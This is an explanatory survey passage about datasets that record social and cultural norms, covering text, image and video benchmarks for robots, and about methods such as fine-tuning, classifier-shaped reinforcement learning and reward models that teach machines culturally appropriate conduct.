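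Human evaluators confirmed that models trained on the collection could make new inferences of this type. *NormBank* acknowledges that nobody knows how quickly its norms will go out of date. More fundamentally, it includes only the conditions that somebody thought to write down.

### The second helping in three formats

The table below records the dinner from the two invented towns in slightly simplified versions of the Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank formats. The entries are also invented.

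| Format | Scenario | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scruples | Title: "Offering my guest more stew after she said no?" The host's account of the evening follows, in 200 words | Author in the wrong: 6. Other party: 5. Everybody: 0. Nobody: 3. More detail needed: 1 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | "Offering my guest more stew after she said no" | "It's rude to press food on someone who has declined it." Social judgement: bad. Agreement: 75–90%. Cultural pressure: against. Legality: legal |
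| NormBank | Behaviour: offer more food. Setting: a home in the ask-again town. Role: host. The guest has declined once | Expected |
| NormBank, with one condition changed | As above, but the guest has declined three times | Unexpected |

The Scruples record has the most detail, and includes the guest's repeated glances at the pot if the host mentions them. It also shows that opinion was divided, but not why. Votes from both towns are counted together, and the five people who blamed the guest may all have come from the ask-again town or may simply have disliked her tone.

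The Social Chemistry record gives a reason that would apply at other dinners and shows that the rule is a matter of manners, not law, but it leaves out the other details of the evening. The annotator who wrote this rule evidently came from the one-offer town. An annotator from the ask-again town might have written that a good host always offers twice. The dataset would then contain both rules, each with high estimated agreement and neither labelled with its town.

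Only the NormBank record includes where the dinner took place and how often the guest had refused, the two facts that determine what conduct is appropriate. It would therefore be the most useful of the three to a serving robot. However, it cannot include the glance at the pot, and if no annotator thought of allergies, the robot would offer the stew to a guest who cannot eat it.

### Scenarios written by language models

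Writing out every such condition by hand takes a long time, but language models can do it quickly. A builder can get clear-cut scenarios from a model with instructions alone. Clausen and colleagues report that builders usually show the model some examples before asking for difficult scenarios. MoralChoice, a dataset from 2023, used both methods, with a model producing easy scenarios from instructions and dilemmas after seeing some that scholars had written. Lay annotators supplied the labels.

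Other builders use a model to alter scenarios that people wrote. The model might change a character's gender, add a role, or write a version that conflicts with the original. This is a cheap way to get near-identical cases with different verdicts, which are rare in web data.

Generated scenarios tend to follow patterns of style and subject that people's own stories lack, and they carry over the biases of the model that wrote them. The survey's main objection is circularity. Suppose one model writes a scenario about a dinner and labels the host's behaviour "rude", and a researcher then uses the item to test another model trained on much the same web text. A correct answer shows only that the two models chose the same label, because no person was asked whether the host was rude.

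Clausen and colleagues allow that relying on a model's output may be acceptable in a normative dataset, where a stated principle determines the right answer and a person can check it. Most of the datasets in their survey, however, are descriptive. They record what people judge, and a model's output cannot replace those judgements. Having people label generated scenarios, as in MoralChoice, removes the most serious part of this problem, but a milder one remains because annotators can judge only the situations that the model produced.

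### Three ancestors

Builders can reuse existing examples instead of generating new ones or paying for them. Of the 45 datasets, 27 are linked to at least one other, either because one includes part of the other or because its builders used the other's items as models. Most of these links lead back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101. All three rely mainly on Reddit and paid online workers, so the datasets derived from them do too. Of the studies in the survey, 60 cover English and 12 cover Chinese, the next most common language.

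Some material has been reused across several datasets. Moral Stories (2021) and the Commonsense Norm Bank (2022) both used rules from Social Chemistry 101. A French team translated Moral Stories, largely by machine, as HistoiresMorales (2025). MMLU (2021), a widely used test of general knowledge, includes items from ETHICS. OpenAI published a translated version of MMLU in 2024, and Global-MMLU (2025) took the translations for 10 of its 14 human-translated languages directly from that version.

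Copying a dataset preserves its faults and adds new ones. The translated questions are still about what is wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020, even in Swahili. Clausen and colleagues also compared the French and German versions of one scenario. In French, the narrator turns up the radio to match a neighbour's noise, but in German the narrator does it to keep the neighbour awake, which is plainly worse.

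The moral questions in ETHICS, MMLU and Global-MMLU all go back to the same annotators, so a language model that does well on all three has not passed three separate tests of moral judgement. Clausen and colleagues therefore call for researchers from several disciplines to build new datasets together, without reusing any existing material.

### Working closely with annotators

Starting again would not help much if the new annotators, like the old ones, worked alone with a page of instructions and nobody to ask. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) tried a different arrangement to label 11,973 comments from news websites by whether each contained reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, moral outrage or alienation (language that treats opponents as inferior or as outsiders).

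The researchers recruited two groups of four annotators in the United States through a staffing agency. (The paper's abstract gives the total as seven.) At the interview, candidates labelled examples while explaining their reasoning aloud. The job was 17 hours a week for ten weeks at a base rate of $15 an hour. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, in which the annotators labelled comments separately, discussed their differences and helped rewrite the definitions. "Compassion", for example, can mean feeling what someone else feels or merely understanding it. The definitions were final after training, but a researcher met each group every week to go over difficult comments.

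The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and labels assigned at random give about 0. Alpha for curiosity was 0.63, against 0.19 in earlier data of similar size from isolated online workers. Constructiveness improved least, with 0.44 against 0.31. Across the five qualities that both datasets covered, the average gain was 0.25.

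The difference is large, but the people, their training and their supervision all changed together, so it is unclear how much the meetings contributed. Clearer definitions may explain part of the difference. In two pilot studies with ordinary online workers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 before the researchers refined the definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 afterwards.

Higher agreement is not always better. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues point out that alpha measures how closely annotators agree, not whether their labels are good. Annotators who meet every week can come to share a mistake. If annotators from the two dinner towns trained together, they might settle on a single answer about the second helping. Alpha would rise, but the dataset would no longer show that the towns differ.

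The method is also expensive. If all eight annotators worked their full hours, their base pay came to about $20,400, or $1.70 a comment, not counting bonuses or the researchers' time. At that rate, labelling 292,000 rules of thumb would cost about half a million dollars. Working closely with a few annotators also makes their backgrounds and views matter more. Annotators said they struggled with comments on Canadian politics, and one found it very hard to stay unbiased about the far right. The dataset was meant to help people talk respectfully across political divides, but none of its annotators placed themselves at the political centre or to the right of it.

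## How is appropriate conduct recorded for robots?

Besides knowing how many times to offer stew, a robot serving dinner has to work out how close to come to the guest, whether to wait for her to finish her story, how much noise its motors may make, where to point its face, and how to act around a toddler or a dog. People handle most of this without thinking, so annotators who write down norms seldom mention it. Some researchers have tried to record it with pictures and video.

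### What a written norm leaves out

Distance is the best-studied example. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones: intimate for the closest relations, personal for friends and wider family, social for acquaintances, and public for strangers. According to *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020), people prefer to keep a new robot in the social zone and let it into the personal zone only after some contact. Their preferences also depend on what the robot looks like.

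*Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* compared recordings of real robots moving through crowds. Pedestrians left more room around robots than around each other. In one set of recordings, the difference was up to 0.23 metres in thin crowds and 0.05 in dense ones. Pedestrians also kept farther from faster robots. In another set, each extra metre per second of robot speed added about 0.4 metres to the gap in thin crowds and 0.2 in dense ones. A robot that copied the distances people keep from each other would therefore probably come too close.

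*Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites a study in which Arab and German participants preferred different distances from a robot during a conversation. Little is known about how culture combines with the other factors that affect preferred distance. Most of the studies that *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* reviewed varied only one factor, and only five varied more than two.

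Such details can be put into words. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) told a language model that a living room contained six people, four of them in a group with a radius of 0.92 metres, and asked whether a robot could appropriately vacuum in the direction it was facing. People could answer easily if they saw the room, but few could picture it from this description.

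### Rated scenes of a robot at home

The living room in that description came from MANNERS-DB, which Tjomsland and colleagues built in 2020. A program placed adults, children and sometimes a pet around a robot in a simulated living room, varied which way they faced, and sometimes turned on music. It generated 1,000 scenes, of which the researchers used 750.

Fifteen online annotators per scene rated how appropriate various robot actions would be, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The actions included vacuuming, mopping, carrying food or furniture, and starting a conversation. Most came in two versions, with the robot either working inside a circle around itself or moving along an arrow, which made 16 in all. Annotators also explained their ratings in their own words and, as an attention check, reported whether the picture contained a child or an animal.

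The acceptability ratings depended strongly on the robot's position. Annotators disliked the robot vacuuming or carrying large objects close to people, but found starting a conversation more appropriate at close range, especially when the robot was facing the group.

Tjomsland and colleagues trained a small neural network on 650 scenes and tested it on the other 100. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that counts large misses more heavily, was 0.48 points on the five-point scale. The researchers considered this satisfactory, but they compared the network only with two variants that learned the actions in stages. They did not compare it with a program that always gives an action's average rating, so it is hard to tell how much the network had learned about context. The network also had an easier task than a robot in a home would, because it received 29 numbers from the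 simulator, including the exact distance to the nearest child, and never had to interpret the pictures.

Still pictures also leave out timing and noise, and MANNERS-DB has only one room. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) used an extended version with five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room. Starting a conversation may be welcome in a crowded living room but disruptive in an equally crowded meeting. The paper's program works from images, analysing the room and the people separately before combining the two. Location helps determine whether an action is appropriate, so it would be a mistake here to make the program ignore differences between locations, as many earlier computer vision methods tried to do.

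People also rate the same action in the same scene differently, and averaging their ratings hides this. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,238 annotations by 444 people to predict each person's ratings, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy. Its predictions were consistently better than those of models that ignored who was rating. The robot would still need some ratings from its owner, and guests may disagree with the owner.

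### Photographs and video of people

Real footage contains situations that a simulator's designers would not think of. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) pairs first-person video of everyday activities with multiple-choice questions about what the camera wearer should do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The best answer is to get to dry ground first, rather than step straight in or move away. The program must also choose the reason that best justifies the action.

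The dataset has 1,853 questions on 1,077 clips. A model drafted the possible answers, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video. Two people then checked each remaining question, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. All the annotators were from the United States.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason for 53.7% of the questions. People scored 92.4%, and always giving the same answer would score 25.3%. The human score is slightly inflated because the checks favoured questions with an agreed answer. The model scores date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Rezaei and colleagues examined answers to 100 of the questions and attributed over 70% of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms and under 25% to misperceiving the scene.

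EgoNormia captures more of a situation than a still picture, but the models received silent video at one frame per second, so a robot could not learn from it when to lower its voice. The clips also show people rather than robots, and the pedestrian recordings suggest that people apply different standards to robots. Rezaei and colleagues wrote 11 extra questions about footage from robots. GPT-4o answered five correctly when given similar examples from EgoNormia, and people answered eight correctly, but 11 questions are too few to show much.

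#### Two countries' television

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 15-second clips from eight television shows, four American and four Chinese. The researchers included workplace dramas and sitcoms because scripted television reflects what audiences expect of each other, and comedy contains plenty of rude behaviour. For each clip, a large video model generated a norm, labelled whether the characters followed or broke it, and listed evidence from their words and body language. Three annotators from the show's country then corrected the model's work.

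The annotators changed 18–26% of the entries for the American shows and 42–53% for the Chinese ones. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the 511 American items but only 14% of the 500 Chinese items. The model's drafts for the Chinese clips were worse, and three people who each rewrite a bad draft are unlikely to produce the same text, so the lower agreement need not mean that Chinese viewers disagree more about manners. Three annotators are also far too few to represent either country.

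For testing, the researchers kept 542 items on which the annotators agreed or a majority formed after two more people judged them. Seven smaller models classified the characters' behaviour as following or breaking the stated norm. The best F1 score was 0.72 for the American clips and 0.65 for the Chinese ones. All the models were worse at citing evidence from body language than from speech.

Varimalla and colleagues also tested one model using only the transcript or only the video. On the American clips, it scored 0.69 from the transcript and 0.56 from the video. On the Chinese clips, it scored 0.43 from the transcript and 0.62 from the video. They suggest that Chinese speakers may convey more through gesture and gaze, but also that the Chinese transcripts may have been worse. If the first explanation is right, datasets of written norms lose more information about some societies than about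 others.

#### Pictures from 16 countries

In *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) turned norms from three existing text datasets into pictures. A language model first rewrote each norm as a *norm–contrast pair*, which states the norm and then what breaking it means. One pair is "chopsticks should not be anchored in food" and "anchoring chopsticks in food is considered disrespectful". The second half makes it clearer what a picture would have to show. They found that the model identified visible details more reliably from the pair than from the norm alone. They dropped norms that a picture cannot capture, such as staying humble.

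The pictures also come in pairs that differ in the detail that matters. In a Japanese example, a guest at a celebration gives a plate decorated with four koi in one picture and three in the other. Four is offensive because the word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. Given the country, a program must label each picture as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit only if both labels are right, so it can't succeed by treating every decorated plate as a good gift.

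The collection has 3,272 picture pairs, chosen from 8,456 candidates. The researchers recruited 212 annotators from the 16 countries, and three of them judged each pair. About 93% of the pictures are AI-generated or AI-edited, because real photographs of these norms are hard to find. Only 14.6% of the pairs contrast a followed norm with a broken one, while 63.7% contrast a followed norm with neutral conduct. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a program can tell meaningful conduct from neutral conduct, but a robot more urgently needs to notice when it is about to offend someone.

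Yerukola and colleagues tested 21 models. Gemini 3 Flash did best, getting both labels right for 25.3% of the pairs, compared with about 11% for random guessing. The models had the most trouble recognising inappropriate conduct. The researchers examined three of the models by type of image, and these did worst on real photographs.

On NormViz, GPT-5.2 improved from 22.7% to 45.3% when it received a written description instead of each picture. On EgoNormia, however, GPT-4o scored 39.8% with video but only 21.0% with a description. The difference probably comes from how the descriptions were written. In NormViz, they were the instructions for making or finding the pictures, so they named the crucial detail, such as chopsticks standing upright in rice. In EgoNormia, a model described each clip and could easily miss the detail that decided the answer. A written description can be enough when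 the writer already knows which details matter, but a robot in an unfamiliar room has to identify them itself.

### Choosing what a robot should do unasked

A robot that acts without orders must make many decisions about appropriate conduct that it could otherwise leave to its owner. The earlier benchmarks RobotEQ and RobotEQ-Video used majority votes to decide what such a robot should do. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) instead asked what particular people want. Twenty volunteers answered a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality, empathy, need for autonomy, experience with robots and trust in them. The researchers kept the ten whose answers differed most.

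Each of the ten participants then looked at 1,800 images and chose the robot actions they preferred from five options. In one image, a wheelchair user is moving through a crowded tourist attraction. One participant wanted the robot to protect her, tell her about accessible routes and ask before helping, while most models suggested a guided tour. The researchers had already removed socially unreasonable options, so the choices show preferences among acceptable actions and give little information about the limits of acceptable conduct.

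Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on predicting each person's choices, with and without information from the questionnaire. The score is the average of two measures. One is the share of images for which the model names at least one action that the person chose. The other is the overlap between the two selections:

overlap = 2 × shared actions ÷ (actions the model named + actions the person chose)

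The best model scored 65.6 out of 100 without the questionnaire and 74.8 with it. The second figure is optimistic, because the researchers reported whichever selection of questionnaire information worked best for each participant and model. A more serious flaw is in the measure itself. Participants chose 2.24 actions per image on average, so a program that named all five actions every time would score about 80, more than any model. In the wheelchair example, the model names one action without the questionnaire and three with it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from naming more actions rather than from matching them better to the person.

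### Among people

All these scores measure how well a program's judgements of pictures or clips match people's. A robot in a dining room also has to choose which moment to judge, which somebody else has already done for a picture. It has to do this with imperfect sensors, and its own movement changes the situation. If the guest leans back as the robot approaches, the robot should probably stop, but rating single scenes doesn't train a program to respond to such changes. Zhang and colleagues state that good results on their benchmark are not evidence that a robot is ready for use among people.

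A better test would put the same physical robot among people in at least two societies and record how they respond to its conduct. A brief search found no clear case of such a test from 2025 or 2026. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) compared attitudes to a public cleaning robot among 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan, but it was an online survey, as was the Moral Machine study of self-driving cars. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) used physical robots, which participants controlled from a great distance, but the task was to pick things up and put them down, which left little opportunity for polite or rude behaviour.

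## How does a machine learn to act on the examples, and how well?

Labelling conduct and choosing it are different tasks. A program trained on labels can label a third offer of stew as unwelcome but may still make the offer. Researchers have connected the two tasks in several ways. Some train a chatbot to copy good replies, or use a program that labels conduct to steer another program that acts. Others train a model to score replies and then reward high scores, or state the relevant norm in words before the machine answers.

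### Copying good replies

The simplest method is imitation. Researchers take a language model that already writes fluently and train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, a step called fine-tuning. For each example, the model receives the conversation so far, and training makes it more likely to produce the reply that a person wrote.

In *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) used imitation to correct a common tendency of chatbots at the time to agree with almost anything. When a user mentioned seeing someone overdose and telling nobody, GPT-3 and two other leading systems condoned it. Developers usually had chatbots respond to such remarks by changing the subject, which interrupts the conversation and can also block harmless talk about race or gender.

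The dataset has 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something objectionable and the other tries to guide them towards better conduct. The researchers built it as follows:

1. They took descriptions of bad conduct from Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and a collection of offensive posts.
2. GPT-3 turned each description into an opening remark, then drafted a question about it and the first speaker's answer. The researchers used a program for this part because writing such remarks could harm people psychologically.
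3. An online worker chose one or two rules of thumb that applied, or wrote new ones, and then wrote a reply based on them.
4. GPT-3 continued the conversation and a worker replied again, up to a limit of six turns.
5. Three workers checked each conversation for incoherent or harsh remarks. The researchers redid 13.9% of the conversations after the first round of checks and 3.5% after the second.

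The instructions told workers how to criticise without putting the other person off. They were to ask questions first, show empathy and suggest something better to do.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned a chatbot, Prost, to take the guiding speaker's part. One version wrote a rule of thumb before each reply, and another wrote only the reply. Human judges preferred the version with rules in 30% of comparisons and the version without them in 22%, and called the rest a tie. They also compared the version with rules to Instruct GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and found Prost more pro-social in 52% of cases and less so in 12%. Prost had an advantage in this comparison because the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

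A harder test used real offensive remarks from Reddit. Prost disagreed with 39% of them and agreed with 5%, while the original GPT-3 disagreed with 11% and agreed with 19%. Instruct GPT-3 stayed neutral 90% of the time, which a user could take for approval. However, an automatic filter flagged 19% of Prost's replies as offensive, compared with 6% for the version without rules of thumb. The researchers think this is because a reply that condemns an insult often repeats it, and the filter cannot distinguish condemning an insult from making one.

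Kim and colleagues warn that their rules of thumb mainly reflect US culture. Almost all the workers were from the United States, and most were white and liberal-leaning. Kim and colleagues also warn that a chatbot trained only on this dataset may become negative, so they mixed in six collections of friendlier conversations. For example, such a chatbot might offer guidance to a host who mentions that her guest declined a second helping, even though she has done nothing wrong.

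Even without that risk, the dataset covers only part of considerate behaviour. It teaches a machine how to respond to somebody else's bad conduct, while EthicsNet wanted examples of mostly good conduct. Imitation is also limited because the program learns from one good reply at a time, with no direct information about which other replies would be worse.

### A comic strip as a guide to action

In *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every panel is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. The strip dates from the 1940s and is about as close as anyone has come to the "storybook" that Watson wanted for machines.

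Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, collected 1,387 sentences from comic strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They fine-tuned several programs on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best program correctly classified 90.8% of the test sentences as proper or improper. Twenty people scored 81.8%, but they seem to have been asked whether the conduct would be surprising, which is a slightly different question.

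The program did much worse on other stories, scoring 74.1% on events from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots, and 65.0% on summaries of science fiction. The paper's other measures imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. For science fiction, such a program would have scored about 63%. The program had still learned something from the comic, since it found about half of the less common kind of *Plotto* event, and a program that always gave the more common label would have found none. But it needed further training on labelled examples from each new source to reach 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on science fiction.

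Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, released the sentences with 819 of the pictures. They trained on a larger share of the sentences and reached 94% accuracy. A program that detects positive and negative sentiment reached only 62%, so the task requires more than recognising cheerful words. One sentence that caused trouble was "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera is bad and owning up is good, but each sentence can have only one label.

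The researchers also wanted to record which principle each boy followed or broke, such as "be responsible". Three annotators per strip chose from a list of 27, and their agreement was only moderate because one act can illustrate several principles. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose two principles for each strip. When people reviewed 100 of its choices, they accepted at least one principle in 93% of cases and both in 61%. Accepting a suggestion is easier than reaching the same answer independently, so these rates are weaker support for GPT-4o's choices than they seem.

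#### From labels to actions

A program that classifies sentences does not act, so Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, combined the 2019 classifier with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. If the reward is only for finishing a task, the program has no reason to be considerate along the way. The researchers tested their combination in three small worlds made of text:

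- **Playground:** a child gets ready for a team game. The program can finish without doing anything either considerate or rude.
- **Superhero:** a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The quickest route involves beating an informant and shooting the robber. A slower one involves doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender.
- **Clerk:** a post-office worker earns points by stamping forms. Helping a customer or colleague forfeits some of those points.

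Online workers described each possible action in a sentence, which the classifier then rated. The simplest way to use the rating was to multiply the task reward by it. Another method, called policy shaping, left the reward alone and changed the choice of action. At each step, the learning program has a score L for every available action *a*, and the classifier's rating adjusts that score:

L′(*a*) = L(*a*) × (rating as proper − rating as improper)

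Suppose that helping a customer and stamping a form both score 2, so the program is equally likely to do either. If the bracket comes to 1.5 for helping and 0.5 for stamping, the adjusted scores are 3 and 1. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its score, so the program would now help about 88% of the time. (As written, the formula has a flaw. Scores can be negative, and then a good rating makes an action less likely.)

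With only the task reward, the program ignored opportunities to be considerate in Playground and took the violent shortcut in Superhero. Policy shaping led it to choose considerate actions about 40% of the time in Playground and more than half the time in Superhero. Multiplying the reward worked even better in Superhero, where the program almost always took the peaceful route.

In Clerk, where helping meant a lower task score, the programs with multiplied rewards hardly ever helped anyone. This may be partly because helping earned no task points, and zero multiplied by a high rating is still zero. Only policy shaping produced much help, and that program earned about 40% of the best task score. Researchers can make it more or less helpful by scaling the ratings. Somebody has to decide how many forms the program should leave unstamped to help a customer, because the labelled sentences don't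 determine that.

The method is also sensitive to wording. Al Nahian and colleagues had three descriptions of every action and tested each set separately. In Superhero, two sets produced mostly peaceful conduct, while the third produced mixed conduct because the classifier had mislabelled some of its sentences. On average, the classifier gave annoying teammates a higher confidence for "proper" (0.35) than for "improper" (0.22), and walking south a higher confidence for "improper" (0.37) than for "proper" (0.28).

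A machine steered in this way responds to a description of the action, so whoever writes the description partly controls what the machine does. For example, "He offered her more stew" and "He pushed more stew on her" could describe the same gesture. The classifier also processes one sentence at a time, so it cannot account for two earlier refusals unless the sentence mentions them.

### Scoring whole replies

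A *reward model* is a program that scores responses, and researchers use the scores to train another model. It learns from *preference pairs*, each of which is two responses to the same scenario with the better one marked. In the ask-again town, a pair might contain the advice to wait a moment and offer again, marked as better, and the advice to clear the dish. Unlike imitation, this method includes examples of worse responses.

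Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained a reward model to recognise culturally appropriate replies. They prepared the data in six steps:

1. They gathered 1,636 norms from three existing collections, CulturalBench, NormAd and a set of questions on food customs called FORK. A language model extracted 911 of these norms from the correct answers to quiz questions. Removing duplicates left 1,629.
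2. GPT-5.5 invented up to three settings for each norm, with different times, places and relationships. It then wrote a scenario and a question for each setting. The norm had to matter to the answer, but the scenario could not state it.
3. The same model tested the scenarios in several roles. In one role it answered without seeing the norm, and in another it compared the answer with the norm and checked whether the scenario gave too few clues or too many. Faulty scenarios went back for revision, and those that still failed after five rounds were dropped. This left 4,430 scenarios from 19 societies.
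4. The researchers set some scenarios aside for testing and kept 222 of these, all based on norms that NormAd states outright. The 222 scenarios form a benchmark called NormCompass. Together with the training and validation scenarios, they make 4,192.
5. Ten language models answered the scenarios, and the researchers generated further answers of deliberately varied quality. GPT-5.6 Sol received the norm and scored each answer from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate).
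6. Two answers to the same scenario with different scores could form a preference pair. The researchers kept at most eight pairs per scenario.

#### From pairs to scores

The reward model gives each answer in a pair a score, r₁ for the better answer and r₂ for the worse one. A formula published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 turns the difference into a probability that the first answer is better:

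P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose the model gives 1.2 to offering again and 0.4 to clearing the dish. The difference is 0.8, so P ≈ 0.69. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −ln P, which is about 0.37 here. If the scores were swapped, P would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training therefore raises the better answer's score relative to the worse one's, and adjusts the scores most when the model has the order wrong.

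Only the difference between the scores matters, so a single score doesn't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. The pairs also don't record how far apart the two answers' grades are, so a pair graded 5 and 1 has the same form as a pair graded 5 and 4.

Yuan and colleagues first used the reward model to choose the best of 16 answers to each NormCompass question. Its choices averaged 3.92, compared with 3.60 for random choice and 3.83 for the best general-purpose reward model, which was more than 17 times larger. In their tests on CultureForest, a separate benchmark of cultural behaviour, all seven general-purpose reward models did worse than random choice when choosing from 16 answers.

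One scenario suggests that this happens because a model that has learned to reward polite wording can miss impolite conduct. Someone receives a farewell gift from colleagues in Germany, where the custom is to open it on the spot. The general-purpose models preferred a gracious answer that advised thanking everyone and opening the gift later in private. The CRISP model preferred the answer that followed the custom.

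#### From scores to behaviour

To improve the answers themselves, the researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The language model in training writes eight answers to a scenario, and the reward model scores them all. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. This suits a reward model whose scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The language model learns from its own answers, so if all eight advise the host to clear the dish, it cannot learn from comparing them that the host should offer again.

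In some runs, the researchers added *norm supervision*. Another program estimated the probability that an answer and its explanation were based on the relevant norm, and a fraction of this probability counted towards the reward. The table gives the average scores of three small language models before and after training.

| Language model | Benchmark | Before | With the reward model | With norm supervision as well |
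|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | NormCompass | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | CultureForest | 56.18 | 57.60 | 60.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | NormCompass | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | CultureForest | 60.07 | 60.08 | 58.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | NormCompass | 2.29 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | CultureForest | 39.93 | 51.79 | 53.72 |

On NormCompass, a score of 3 means the advice is mixed or too vague to judge, and a 4 means it is mostly right but has a limited practical defect. Qwen3-4B rose from slightly above 3 to nearly 4, a useful gain for such a small model.

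The results for Qwen3-8B are less clear. It improved on NormCompass, but on CultureForest the reward model made no difference and norm supervision lowered the score. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers in the wrong format, which scored zero. Among correctly formatted answers, the CultureForest average rose only slightly, from 60.69 to 61.24. Formatting also accounts for part of the DeepSeek model's gain on NormCompass, which falls from 0.80 to 0.52 when only correctly formatted answers count.

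Training with the reward model also made a language model's answers worse, on average, in scenarios where it had clearly identified the norm before training. Norm supervision recovered part of this loss. Training with a general-purpose reward model had a much larger side effect. It raised Qwen3-4B's score to 3.52 on NormCompass but lowered its score from 56 to 24 on CultureForest, another test of appropriate conduct.

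#### Who checked the grader?

The weakest point of this work is that GPT-5.6 Sol both scored the answers used for the preference pairs and graded the trained models on NormCompass. If it misjudges conduct, the reward model will learn its errors, the trained models will repeat them, and GPT-5.6 Sol will grade them higher for doing so. Clausen and colleagues' objection about circularity applies here, although the norms at least came from existing collections.

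To check the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, two people independently scored 100 answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 between the people and the grader and 0.70 between the two people. The grader agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it applies a stated norm sensibly.

The check cannot show that the norms are right, because the annotators used the same norms and scoring criteria as the program. If a norm misdescribes Thai manners, the program and both annotators would mark down a well-mannered Thai answer. Two annotators are also unlikely to know the customs of all 19 societies. CultureForest is a more independent test because it has its own scoring program, though some of the same researchers built it. The mixed results there are a reason to treat the NormCompass gains with some caution.

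### Stating the norm first

Because retraining a language model is expensive and norms change, Kim and colleagues built a separate program, Canary, that reads a conversation, labels how much caution it needs and writes rules of thumb for it. The best version started from Delphi, a model that other researchers had trained on moral judgements. That version chose the right caution label 77% of the time, though it sometimes wrote irrelevant rules.

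The researchers added Canary's rules to GPT-3's instructions without changing the model itself. Human judges preferred the resulting replies two to three times as often as replies produced without the rules, both for pro-sociality and overall. With the rules, GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3 overall and did better on pro-sociality.

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to norms from many societies. It fine-tuned one language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to state the norms relevant to a scenario. A second, unmodified model receives those norms with the user's question and writes the reply. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the stated norm leads the second model to mention suitable clothing too.

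Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions into 1,290 training examples. In each example, a person has not yet acted, follows the norm or breaks it. For the ask-again town, the guest might have just declined, the host might offer again, or the host might clear the dish. In all three cases, the program's output should be that a host is expected to offer twice. Training on all three helps prevent the program from confusing what the host did with what people expect.

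#### Does the training help?

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the replies by extracting their claims about norms and comparing these with a reference norm. *Coverage* is the share of replies with at least one matching claim. *Faithfulness* is the average share of a reply's claims that match. If one of a reply's four claims matches, the reply counts in full towards coverage but only 25% towards faithfulness.

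On 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, stating the norm before replying raised the coverage of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 52.4% to 76.8% and its faithfulness from 31.7% to 53.2%. When Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model directly on replies to the same training scenarios, coverage reached only 58.8% and faithfulness 39.1%.

However, most of the gain in coverage did not depend on the special training. An untrained Qwen3.5-9B reached 72.7% coverage when the researchers simply asked it to state the norm. Training made more difference to faithfulness, which was 43.4% without it. With three examples in its instructions, the untrained model reached 74.1% coverage and 49.3% faithfulness.

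Two people then scored 200 replies to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them:

| How the system produced the reply | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Small model answers directly | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuned small model answers directly | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| Untrained model states the norm after three examples | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| NORMCRAFT states the norm | 73.0% | 45.8% |

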